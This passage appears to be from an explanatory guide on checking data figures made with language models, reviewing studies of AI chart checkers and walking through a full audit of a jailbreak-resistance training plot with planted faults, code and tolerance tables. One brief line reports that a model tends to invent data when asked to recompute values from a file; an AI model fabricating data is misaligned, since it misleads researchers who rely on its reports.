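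The most optimistic result comes from Das and Mueller (2026), who built a dashboard called *MisVisFix* on GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7. Their prompts take the model step by step through 74 known chart faults. On 450 charts, 90 of which had no faults, the system found 98% of the faults, and 94% of its warnings were correct. Without the structured prompts, the same models found 66% of the faults, and 72% of their warnings were correct.

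A checklist clearly helped in that test, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Seto and colleagues also gave newer models a list of faults with definitions and got much worse results. The step-by-step prompts may account for some of the difference. The charts probably do too, because Das and Mueller took their misleading examples from the collection that the 74 categories came from, so every fault was on the list. They were also testing their own system.

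### EDAgent: keep, qualify or reconsider

These models all judged a picture, but a system called EDAgent also uses statistics computed from the data. *Do the Numbers Match the Plot?* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which is designed for exploratory data analysis, the first look at a new dataset. One model writes code that computes statistics from the data files. A second, GPT-5.1, turns the output into findings and asks for a chart that could show a weakness in each one, such as an outlier or a skewed group. The system draws the charts, and GPT-5.1 compares each with the finding that prompted it. It then keeps, qualifies or reconsiders the finding, and records which feature of the chart led to that decision.

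In one example, the code computed a correlation of −0.34 between horsepower and sales among passenger cars. In the scatter plot, the Dodge Viper sat far from the other cars, with about 450 horsepower and low sales, and the rest showed no clear trend. EDAgent kept the number but added that it might depend heavily on the Viper, and suggested recomputing it without that car. A reader of the final report can trace this warning back to a specific chart.

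Fu and colleagues ran the system on 87 public datasets and had GPT-5.1 rate each report from 1 to 5 on six qualities.

| Quality | Reports with the top score |
|---|---|
| Coherent analysis | 96.6% |
| Charts used to test the statistics | 93.1% |
| Text agrees with the data and charts | 87.4% |
| Specific next steps | 75.9% |
| Charts add to the numbers | 70.1% |
| Warnings about problems in the data | 52.9% |

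These scores are weak evidence that the system works. GPT-5.1 was grading its own work, since it had also written the plotting code, compared the charts with the findings and composed the reports. It graded each report once, and no person checked its ratings. It was given only a sample of facts about each dataset, so it couldn't verify every number. The study also doesn't compare the system with any other complete system. Fu and colleagues acknowledge all of this and present the scores as descriptive.

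Another difficulty is that one of the 87 test datasets is Iris, a table of flower measurements used in many tutorials. EDAgent correctly reported that petal size separates the species best, but a system could have reported the same from what it already knew about Iris, without looking at the chart. Bluffbench alters famous datasets, including Iris, to test whether a model is reading the chart or relying on prior knowledge.

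EDAgent mainly checks whether a statistic fairly summarizes the data, and it doesn't check whether the chart is drawn correctly. Fu and colleagues warn that a generated chart can show the wrong subset or scale. Because separate code produces the statistics and the chart, such a fault might show up as a disagreement between them. But the system runs in one direction, so it can't redraw a chart or recompute a statistic after the comparison. It resolves a conflict by rewriting or dropping the claim, so a faulty chart could lead it to weaken a correct statement. The published examples don't show how often this happens, because in all of them the system kept or qualified the claim.

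### Keeping the claim away from the checker

The case for using models as checkers is that they are cheap and improving. Seto and colleagues asked each model about 14,600 questions and paid between $194 and $1,169 per model, or roughly one to eight cents per question. At that price, a researcher can have a model recheck every figure after every edit, which few colleagues would agree to do. The bluffbench scores also suggest that a weakness in one year's models may be largely gone by the next.

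The objection is that a reviewer with the same expectations as the author will repeat the author's mistakes. If 10 of 100 figures have a fault, a reviewer that misses 30% of faults at random leaves about three. But if the reviewer shares the expectations that kept the author from noticing the faults, it may miss most of the 10, even if it does well on a benchmark of randomly planted faults. Using models from several companies doesn't guarantee independence, as Schwartz found when three of them missed the same terms in his calculation.

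People have this weakness too. *Your AI can't see gorillas* (2025) describes a study by Itai Yanai and Martin Lercher in which students analysed data that formed a picture of a gorilla when plotted. Students given a hypothesis to test were much less likely to notice the gorilla than those who explored the data freely.

An author can reduce the problem by giving the checker the image without the caption, the abstract or the conversation that produced the figure. In Altman and Couch's experiment, a model that otherwise misread the plots described them mostly accurately when tested this way. The model with the expectation shouldn't be the one to compare the description with the claim, because it didn't use the better description. If the checker returns numbers, a few lines of code can make the comparison. For the figure about sycophancy, the author could ask a fresh model for the value of each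 named curve at turn 5, then compare its answers with the stored results.

```python
reading = {"control": 22, "steered": 58}  # from a model that saw only the image
stored = df[df["turn"] == 5].set_index("condition")["rate"]
for name, value in reading.items():
    print(name, value, stored[name], abs(value - stored[name]) < 5)
```

Here both lines end in `False` because the legend is swapped. The checker didn't need an opinion about whether steering should work, but it could still have guessed from the word "steered". To rule this out, the author can redraw the figure with neutral names such as "A" and "B" and ask again. This tests whether the model can read the curves, but the author still has to check the real labels.

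A fault such as a swapped legend can make a surprising result look ordinary, and even a good description of the image won't reveal it. The checker can find such a fault only by comparing the figure with the stored values, so it also needs to recompute the plotted values in code. It should work from the source data and a written definition of what the figure shows, such as "mean validation loss at each step, over both seeds", without seeing the plotting script.

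Recomputing the values avoids the errors models make when reading plots, but the new script can contain the same error as the old one. For the training log in the first section, it might drop the second seed again, so it too should print its row counts. The author should also check that the script opens the real file, because Gemini 3 Pro tends to invent data.

If the source data are unavailable, the checker can work from a table extracted from the image, or redraw the chart more plainly. Blasilli and Angelini cite work by Tonglet and colleagues in which these two methods improved models' accuracy on misleading charts by up to about 20%. An extracted table contains only what the picture shows, so the checker can use it to catch a truncated axis but not a figure drawn from the wrong file.

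Before relying on a checker, the author can test it on the figure itself. The author makes two copies, one unchanged and one with a planted fault such as a swapped legend or a bar at the wrong height, and sends each to a fresh session with the same prompt. If the checker passes both copies, it can't detect the fault, and if it flags both, it would probably have flagged anything. Testing several kinds of fault is more informative, because a model that finds a missing legend may still miss a wrong axis range.

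## A complete audit of one figure

Most people who make charts with a language model check them by eye. For *Vibe Analysis*, Spivak, Krishna and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 data visualisation practitioners from eight countries in September and October 2025 and asked how they verified the models' output.

| Check | Practitioners who described it, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Looking for visible errors | 8 |
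| Checking a few data points | 5 |
| Checking descriptive statistics, such as the minimum and maximum | 5 |
| Running the model's code | 4 |
| Going back to the raw data | 3 |
| Asking the same model or another one to check | 3 |
| Reading the code | 2 |

The interviews lasted about half an hour, so someone who didn't mention the raw data may still use it. Spivak and colleagues also warn that the counts don't show how common each habit is in the profession. But the order is plausible, because some of the practitioners work in Excel or Tableau and don't write code, and chat tools often show a chart without the code behind it.

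One practitioner said the most common problem was code that runs and produces output that looks fine at first glance, but groups the data incorrectly. Others mentioned errors in filtering and in removing duplicates. Looking at the chart rarely reveals these errors, because nothing in it looks odd. The figure below has four planted faults, none of them visible.

### The figure

A researcher trains three chatbots, A, B and C, to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. Every 1,000 training steps, she saves a checkpoint of each model and attacks it with the same set of prompts. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that work, so lower is better. A language model writes the plotting script, which draws one line per model with ten checkpoints on each, 30 points in all.

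The caption reads: "Attack success rate during training, 500 attacks per checkpoint. Only Model C falls below 20%, and it stays there from step 5,000." The paper also has a small results table.

| Model | Rate at step 10,000 | Mean over all checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| A | 26.5% | 39.6% |
| B | 14.0% | 31.4% |
| C | 9.0% | 24.6% |

### Title, units, ticks and sample sizes

The vertical axis is titled "Attack success rate (%)" and runs from 0 to 70 with a tick every 10 points. The horizontal axis runs from step 1,000 to step 10,000 with evenly spaced ticks, which matches the evenly spaced checkpoints. Both axes are linear, and the units match the table.

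The lines have no markers, so the auditor can't count the points. This is common. Turner, Korevaar and colleagues (2023) found in *Effect estimates can be accurately calculated with data digitally extracted* that only 26 of 43 graphs from public health research showed distinct points. The people reading the graphs sometimes missed points, mostly on graphs that showed only a line.

The auditor can prove the sample size is wrong without opening a file. With 500 attacks, each success adds 0.2 percentage points, so a rate can be 26.4% or 26.6% but not 26.5%, which would need 132.5 successes. With 200 attacks, 26.5% is exactly 53 successes. This check works only for small samples and rates printed to a decimal place. With 1,000 attacks, every tenth of a point is possible.

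### Choosing what to read

The auditor next reads a few values off the figure and writes them down before computing anything, because people easily misread a plot as showing the number they expect. The readings should include the highest and lowest points, both ends of each curve, and the point that the claim depends on.

The three curves appear to fall steadily, so six readings, the first and last points of each curve, also cover their highest and lowest values. Checking the claim that Model C's rate drops below 20% for good at step 5,000 requires a seventh reading at that step. The claim that only Model C gets below 20% depends on the lowest values of the other two curves, which are already among the six.

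### How far off a correct reading can be

Before calling a difference a mismatch, the auditor has to know how far a careful reading by eye can be from the true value. *VisQuiz* (2022) cites earlier work showing that people's estimates of percentages are typically multiples of 5 or 10. Someone who judges a value correctly but rounds it to the nearest 5 can be off by up to 2.5 percentage points. *Task-Based Effectiveness of Basic Visualizations* (2017) found that people look up single values less accurately on line charts than on bar charts or in tables.

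In *Crowdsourcing Graphical Perception*, Heer and Bostock (2010) paid online workers to estimate the difference between two marked values on an axis from 0 to 100. The paper reports average errors only in a chart whose error axis runs from 1 to 8 units, so a typical error was a few units. Gridlines reduced the errors. Errors were larger on charts 40 pixels tall than on taller ones, but increasing the height beyond 80 pixels did not significantly reduce them. Half the distance between two ticks, which is 5 points in this figure, is therefore a reasonable tolerance for values read by eye.

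Digitising software is much more accurate. In WebPlotDigitizer, a widely used tool, the auditor clicks on known ticks on each axis and then on the points to be measured, and the software converts screen positions into values. Several groups have compared its output with the original numbers:

- *Contextualizing the biological relevance of standardized high‐resolution respirometry to assess mitochondrial function* compared 80 digitised values with its authors' own measurements and found an average deviation of 0.85%.
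- *Crack width and crack spacing in reinforced and prestressed concrete elements* used 24 graphs whose values also appeared in tables. The ratio of digitised to printed values averaged 1.001 for steel stresses, with a spread of 0.7%, and 0.994 for crack widths, with a spread of 2.6%.
- Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PlotGround*, had four reviewers digitise 1,205 values from biology preprints and compare them with values recomputed from the deposited data. A gap above 2%, or a target that was hard to identify or read, triggered a second look. That happened 131 times, so at least 89% of the readings were within 2%.

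A percentage alone is a poor tolerance, though, because a misplaced click shifts the reading by the same amount whether the value is large or small. In the concrete study, the largest error in a crack width was 0.01 millimetres, which is about 7% of a typical crack's width of 0.14 millimetres. An error of 2% on Model C's final rate of 9% would be 0.18 points, or less than two pixels on an axis 600 pixels tall.

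So part of the tolerance should depend on the axis. The finance paper *Variance and volatility swap valuation with nonlinear liquidity-feedback stochastic volatility* allowed about 0.5 units on an axis from 1,280 to 1,440 (0.3% of the axis height) and treated a gap of 1.86 as too large to be a reading error. A more cautious rule is to allow 1% of the axis height or 2% of the value, whichever is larger. For the figure audited here, this gives a tolerance of 0.7 points for low values and 1.2 points for the highest.

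The rule works only if the auditor reads at the right horizontal position. Turner and colleagues had four people digitise 43 graphs. The vertical values were nearly exact, but depending on the reader, the time positions were off by half a period or more in 9% to 35% of the graphs, often because the ticks didn't line up with the points. A horizontal slip causes a larger vertical error where the line is steep. Model C's curve falls 14 points between steps 1,000 and 2,000, so reading it 100 steps too far to the right produces an error of 1.4 points. Between steps 9,000 and 10,000, the same slip produces an error of 0.1 points. Readings on steep stretches therefore need a wider tolerance, unless the auditor reads exactly at a checkpoint.

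A model can do the reading, but it raises more false alarms. Zhang and colleagues tested sixteen models on 1,119 of their questions. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, was within 5% of the true value on 87.5% of questions and within 2% on 73.8%. If its errors were independent, it would get all seven readings within 5% only about 39% of the time (0.875^7), so a correct figure would fail the audit more often than it passed.

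The models also struggle to interpolate between the ticks of a log axis and tend to report the nearest tick. For one bar with a value of 4.99, on an axis whose last labelled tick was 4, eight of the sixteen answered 4. An auditor who uses a model should reread the value with software before calling a mismatch a fault.

### Recomputing the values

The raw log, `attacks.jsonl`, has one row per attack, with the model, the step and whether the attack succeeded. A few lines of code that share nothing with the plotting script compute every rate from this log.

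```python
log = pd.read_json("attacks.jsonl", lines=True)
check = log.groupby(["model", "step"])["success"].agg(["size", "mean"])
print(len(check), check["size"].unique())
print(check["mean"].nlargest(3))
```

The first line of output, `30 [200]`, shows that all 30 combinations of model and step are present with 200 attacks each, which confirms the arithmetic from the table. The highest rate in the log is 71%, for Model C at step 6,000. Nothing in the figure is higher than about 62%, so the auditor takes an eighth reading from the figure for that model and step.

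| Point | By eye | With software | From the log | Software error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, step 1,000 | 60 | 60.2 | 62.0 | 1.8 |
| B, step 1,000 | 60 | 61.8 | 60.0 | 1.8 |
| C, step 1,000 | 60 | 58.1 | 58.0 | 0.1 |
| A, step 10,000 | 20 | 20.8 | 26.5 | 5.7 |
| B, step 10,000 | 25 | 26.6 | 14.0 | 12.6 |
| C, step 10,000 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.0 | 0.1 |
| C, step 5,000 | 15 | 15.8 | 16.0 | 0.2 |
| C, step 6,000 | 15 | 15.4 | 71.0 | 55.6 |

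Model C matches everywhere except at step 6,000, where a checkpoint is missing and the line runs straight from 16% to 15% without marking the gap.

The labels for models A and B look swapped. The curve labeled B starts at 61.8% and ends at 26.6%, which fits A's values in the log. If the swap were the only fault, the curve labeled A would end at 14.0%, B's true final rate, but it ends at 20.8%. The difference is far outside the tolerance, so a second fault must have changed B's values. Correcting only the legend would leave B's curve wrong.

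The sample size also affects the claim about Model C. At step 5,000, 32 of 200 attacks succeeded, a rate of 16%. The 95% interval for that rate is roughly 11% to 21% with the true sample size of 200, and would be 13% to 19% with 500. The data don't establish that the attack success rate on Model C was below 20% at that step.

This uncertainty shouldn't widen the tolerance for the readings. The figure and the log describe the same 200 attacks, so they should agree regardless of sampling noise. A 7-point mismatch between the plotted rate and the log is a data error, even when a 7-point difference between two models could be due to chance.

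### Comparing with the results table

The table's final rates match the log for all three models, so the errors for A and B are in the figure. The table also lists B at 14.0%, which contradicts the caption's claim that only C is below 20%.

The table's means for A and B match the log, but C's mean in the log is 29.2%, not 24.6%. Leaving out step 6,000 gives exactly 24.6%. The figure omits the same checkpoint, probably because someone copied a filter from one script to the other. If the auditor had digitised C's nine plotted checkpoints, their mean would have matched the table. An author who checked the figure only against the table would therefore have missed the worst result in the experiment.

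### Regenerating the figure

The auditor now works in a copy of the project, deletes everything derived from the raw log, and reruns the plotting script. Only one curve changes. The curve labeled A now ends at 14.0% instead of 21%, while the curve labeled B still ends at 26.5%. Both values are correct, but the labels are swapped, since 14.0% belongs to B and 26.5% belongs to A. The old figure therefore had two separate faults. It plotted B's data from a stale file, and it swapped the labels.

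To confirm the swap, the auditor marks every attack on Model B as failed in a copy of the log and redraws the plot. The curve labeled A drops to zero.

Regenerating the figure doesn't restore Model C's missing checkpoint, because the same script leaves it out again. If the auditor had accepted the regenerated figure without further checks, it would still have had a swapped legend, a missing collapse and the wrong sample size in its caption.

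### The plotting script, last

The auditor reads the script last because it contains the author's reasons, and a comment such as "drop outliers" sounds sensible to someone who hasn't yet seen what the line removed. By this point the auditor knows which faults to look for and finds them in a few lines of code.

```python
if Path("rates_cache.csv").exists():
    rates = pd.read_csv("rates_cache.csv")
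else:
    log = pd.read_json("attacks.jsonl", lines=True)
    rates = (log.groupby(["model", "step"], sort=False)["success"]
             .mean().mul(100).reset_index(name="rate"))
    rates.to_csv("rates_cache.csv", index=False)
rates = rates[rates["rate"] <= 70]  # drop outliers
for model in rates["model"].unique():
    part = rates[rates["model"] == model]
    ax.plot(part["step"], part["rate"])
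ax.legend(["A", "B", "C"])
```

The cache holds results from Model B's first evaluation, which ran without the system prompt (the model's standing instructions). The researcher repeated the evaluation and replaced B's rows in the log, but the script kept reading the cache. The filter removes the 71%. Model B comes first in the log because she evaluated it first, so the script draws B's curve first and the legend labels it A.

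Each of these lines would pass a quick review, because caching saves time, extreme values are often measurement errors, and the legend lists three models in alphabetical order. The filter would also have interfered with the usual version of the swap test, since adding 100 to B's rates would have pushed them all above 70 and removed B's curve.

With the faults corrected, B and C both fall below 20%, and C does so about 3,000 steps earlier. C ends 5 points below B, whereas the published figure showed a 12-point gap between C and the next-best curve. With 200 attacks per model, the 95% interval for the 5-point gap is about 6 points either way, so C's lead could be chance. At step 6,000, 142 of 200 attacks on C succeeded. The model may have lost its resistance for a while, or something may have gone wrong in the evaluation. In either case, the researcher needs to read those replies before she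 recommends C to anyone.

### Random readings and chosen ones

The auditor could have picked points at random instead. Suppose a share f of the points is wrong. One random reading lands on a correct point with probability 1 − f, and k independent readings all land on correct points with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of finding at least one wrong point is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^k.

| Share of wrong points | 5 readings | 10 readings | Readings needed for a 90% chance |
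|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 230 |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 22 |
| 30% | 83% | 97% | 7 |

A few matching readings prove little. By the same formula, if 45% of the points were wrong, five random readings would still all match about one time in twenty. In a small figure, readings without repeats are slightly more likely to find an error than the formula predicts. If three of 30 points are wrong, five such readings have a 43% chance of finding at least one, compared with 41% from the formula.

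Random readings suit errors scattered over the figure, such as mistyped values, but stale files and swapped legends affect a whole series, by amounts that vary along it. Model B in the audited figure is an example. Its two evaluations, in percent, were as follows.

| Step (thousands) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old evaluation | 60 | 52 | 45 | 39 | 34 | 30 | 27 | 24.5 | 22.5 | 21 |
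| New evaluation | 60 | 51 | 43 | 36 | 30 | 25 | 21 | 18 | 16 | 14 |
| Difference | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 7 |

Suppose the stale file were the only fault. By eye, with a tolerance of 5 points, only the last four differences are detectable, so 4 of the figure's 30 plotted points are detectably wrong. Five random readings would find at least one of them about 51% of the time. With software, the tolerance is smaller and eight differences exceed it, which raises the chance to 79%. A single reading at the end of B's curve would find the fault every time, even by eye.

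The same goes for a swapped legend. A's and B's true rates are 2 points apart at the first checkpoint and 12.5 at the last, and random readings on C's curve can't show whether A and B are swapped. The difference is larger for the missing checkpoint, which five random readings would include only one time in six, while looking up the log's highest value finds it directly.

People usually rerun an experiment because something was wrong with a result they cared about, so the headline number is a good place to look for a difference, even though stale files don't always differ most at the end. Checking that number also protects the conclusion, which matters more than finding as many wrong points as possible.

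Chosen points can miss a typing error in the middle of a curve, so a few random ones are worth adding when the auditor has only a picture. If the plotted arrays are available, sampling is unnecessary because a short script can compare all 30 values. Sampling is also unnecessary for a figure saved as a vector PDF, because the file stores the position of every point and software can extract those positions far more precisely than a person can by clicking on them.

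### How much checking is enough

No study seems to have measured how much checking a plot needs. The closest evidence comes from the interviews with 18 practitioners. Four used model-made results only internally, ten shared them after changing or verifying them, and four shared them openly.

For an exploratory plot, which the researcher uses to decide what to try next, a one-minute check is usually enough. The script should print the number of rows and points and the highest and lowest values in the log. The researcher should compare these with the figure, then check the one value that her next decision depends on. In the audited figure, comparing the printed values would have exposed the missing checkpoint and the sample size, and checking B's final rate would have exposed the swapped legend. The stale file affects only the curve named A, so finding it would have taken a second reading,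 at the end of that curve. Most exploratory plots will never be looked at again. For 100 of them, these checks would take under two hours, while full audits at half an hour each would take 50 hours.

An exploratory plot needs the full audit if it makes an idea look hopeless, because the project may end before anyone finds an error in the plot. If a plot makes an idea look promising, further experiments will probably expose any error. A plot used to decide which checkpoint to deploy also needs the full audit, even if only the team sees it.

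A published figure needs every step of the audit, done by a person or a fresh model session that didn't write the script. All the values need to be recomputed, not just a sample. The audit has to follow the last edit, but it doesn't take long. In Turner and colleagues' study, one reader took less than four minutes on average to digitise a graph, and the median graph had 40 points. *PlotPick* (2026) notes that digitising tools can save a record of an extraction so that others can repeat it. That record belongs in the figure's provenance record.

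Authors can also make the next audit cheaper by publishing the source data. Zhang and colleagues asked the coding agent Claude Code 500 questions about values in published papers. With the figures, its answers were within 5% for 90.0% of the questions, at a cost of $0.41 each. With the source tables, that rose to 97.4%, at $0.11 each.

### When the log is wrong

These checks all compare the figure with the log, so they can't find errors in the log itself. Suppose the program that attacked Model C failed to find the weights for step 10,000 and silently loaded those for step 9,000 again. The log would contain 200 rows for each step, with rates of 10% and 9%, which is consistent with two noisy measurements of the same model. The readings, the recomputation, the table and the regenerated figure would all give the same final rate, even though the weights for step 10,000 had never been tested.

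Turner and colleagues' study suggests that this is a real possibility. They obtained the data behind 60 published time series, mostly from the authors. They excluded three because the data didn't match the published graph and another three because the data contained errors. These numbers are small, but they are no reason to trust the stored data more than the picture.

A mismatch doesn't show which side is wrong either. Zhang and colleagues found eight figures that disagreed with their own deposited data and could not explain any of the differences. One bar ended near 7.7 where the data gave 8.28. In a plot of survival curves, the group names seemed not to match the data, most clearly at the endpoint, where the figure and the records showed different groups dying out first. GPT-5.6 Sol's readings agreed with the figure every time, which confirms the mismatch but not its cause. The figure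 may show the wrong values, or the deposited file may be the wrong one. The general rate of such mismatches is probably higher than eight out of 1,205, because the system that wrote the questions had already discarded values that were far from its own reading of the figure.

An auditor needs evidence from outside a log to find errors in it. The researcher could rerun the attacks on one saved checkpoint, or read 20 of the replies behind a headline rate to check whether the attacks counted as successes actually succeeded. She could also include a model whose result she knows in advance, such as a program that refuses every request. That program should score 0%, and if it scores 6%, the scoring is wrong for the other models too.

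The table lists, for each kind of fault, the check that finds it most directly and one that it can pass.

| Fault | Check that finds it | Check that it can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Bar or point at the wrong height | Order test, then spot-reading | Comparing the printed labels with the results table |
| Truncated axis or unmarked log scale | Reading the ticks | Any comparison of values |
| Dates or steps spaced as categories | Comparing tick spacing with tick values | Reading the value above a tick label |
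| Swapped legend | Reading where the curves are furthest apart | Reading near a crossing; regeneration |
| Spike hidden by smoothing or a filter | Looking for the log's highest and lowest values in the figure | Reading typical points; regeneration |
| Wrong sample size in the caption | Counting the log's rows | Every reading of a plotted value |
| Caption that contradicts the plot | Testing each claim against the plot | Comparing the plot with the log |
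| Stale file | Recomputing from the raw log; regeneration | Spot-reading against the stale file |
| Values typed into the script | Searching for a script that opens no file; recomputing from the raw log | Regeneration that only reruns the script |
| Same wrong filter in figure and table | Recomputing from the raw log with new code | Comparing the figure with the table |
| Wrong log | Rerunning part of the experiment; a model with a known result | Every check above |
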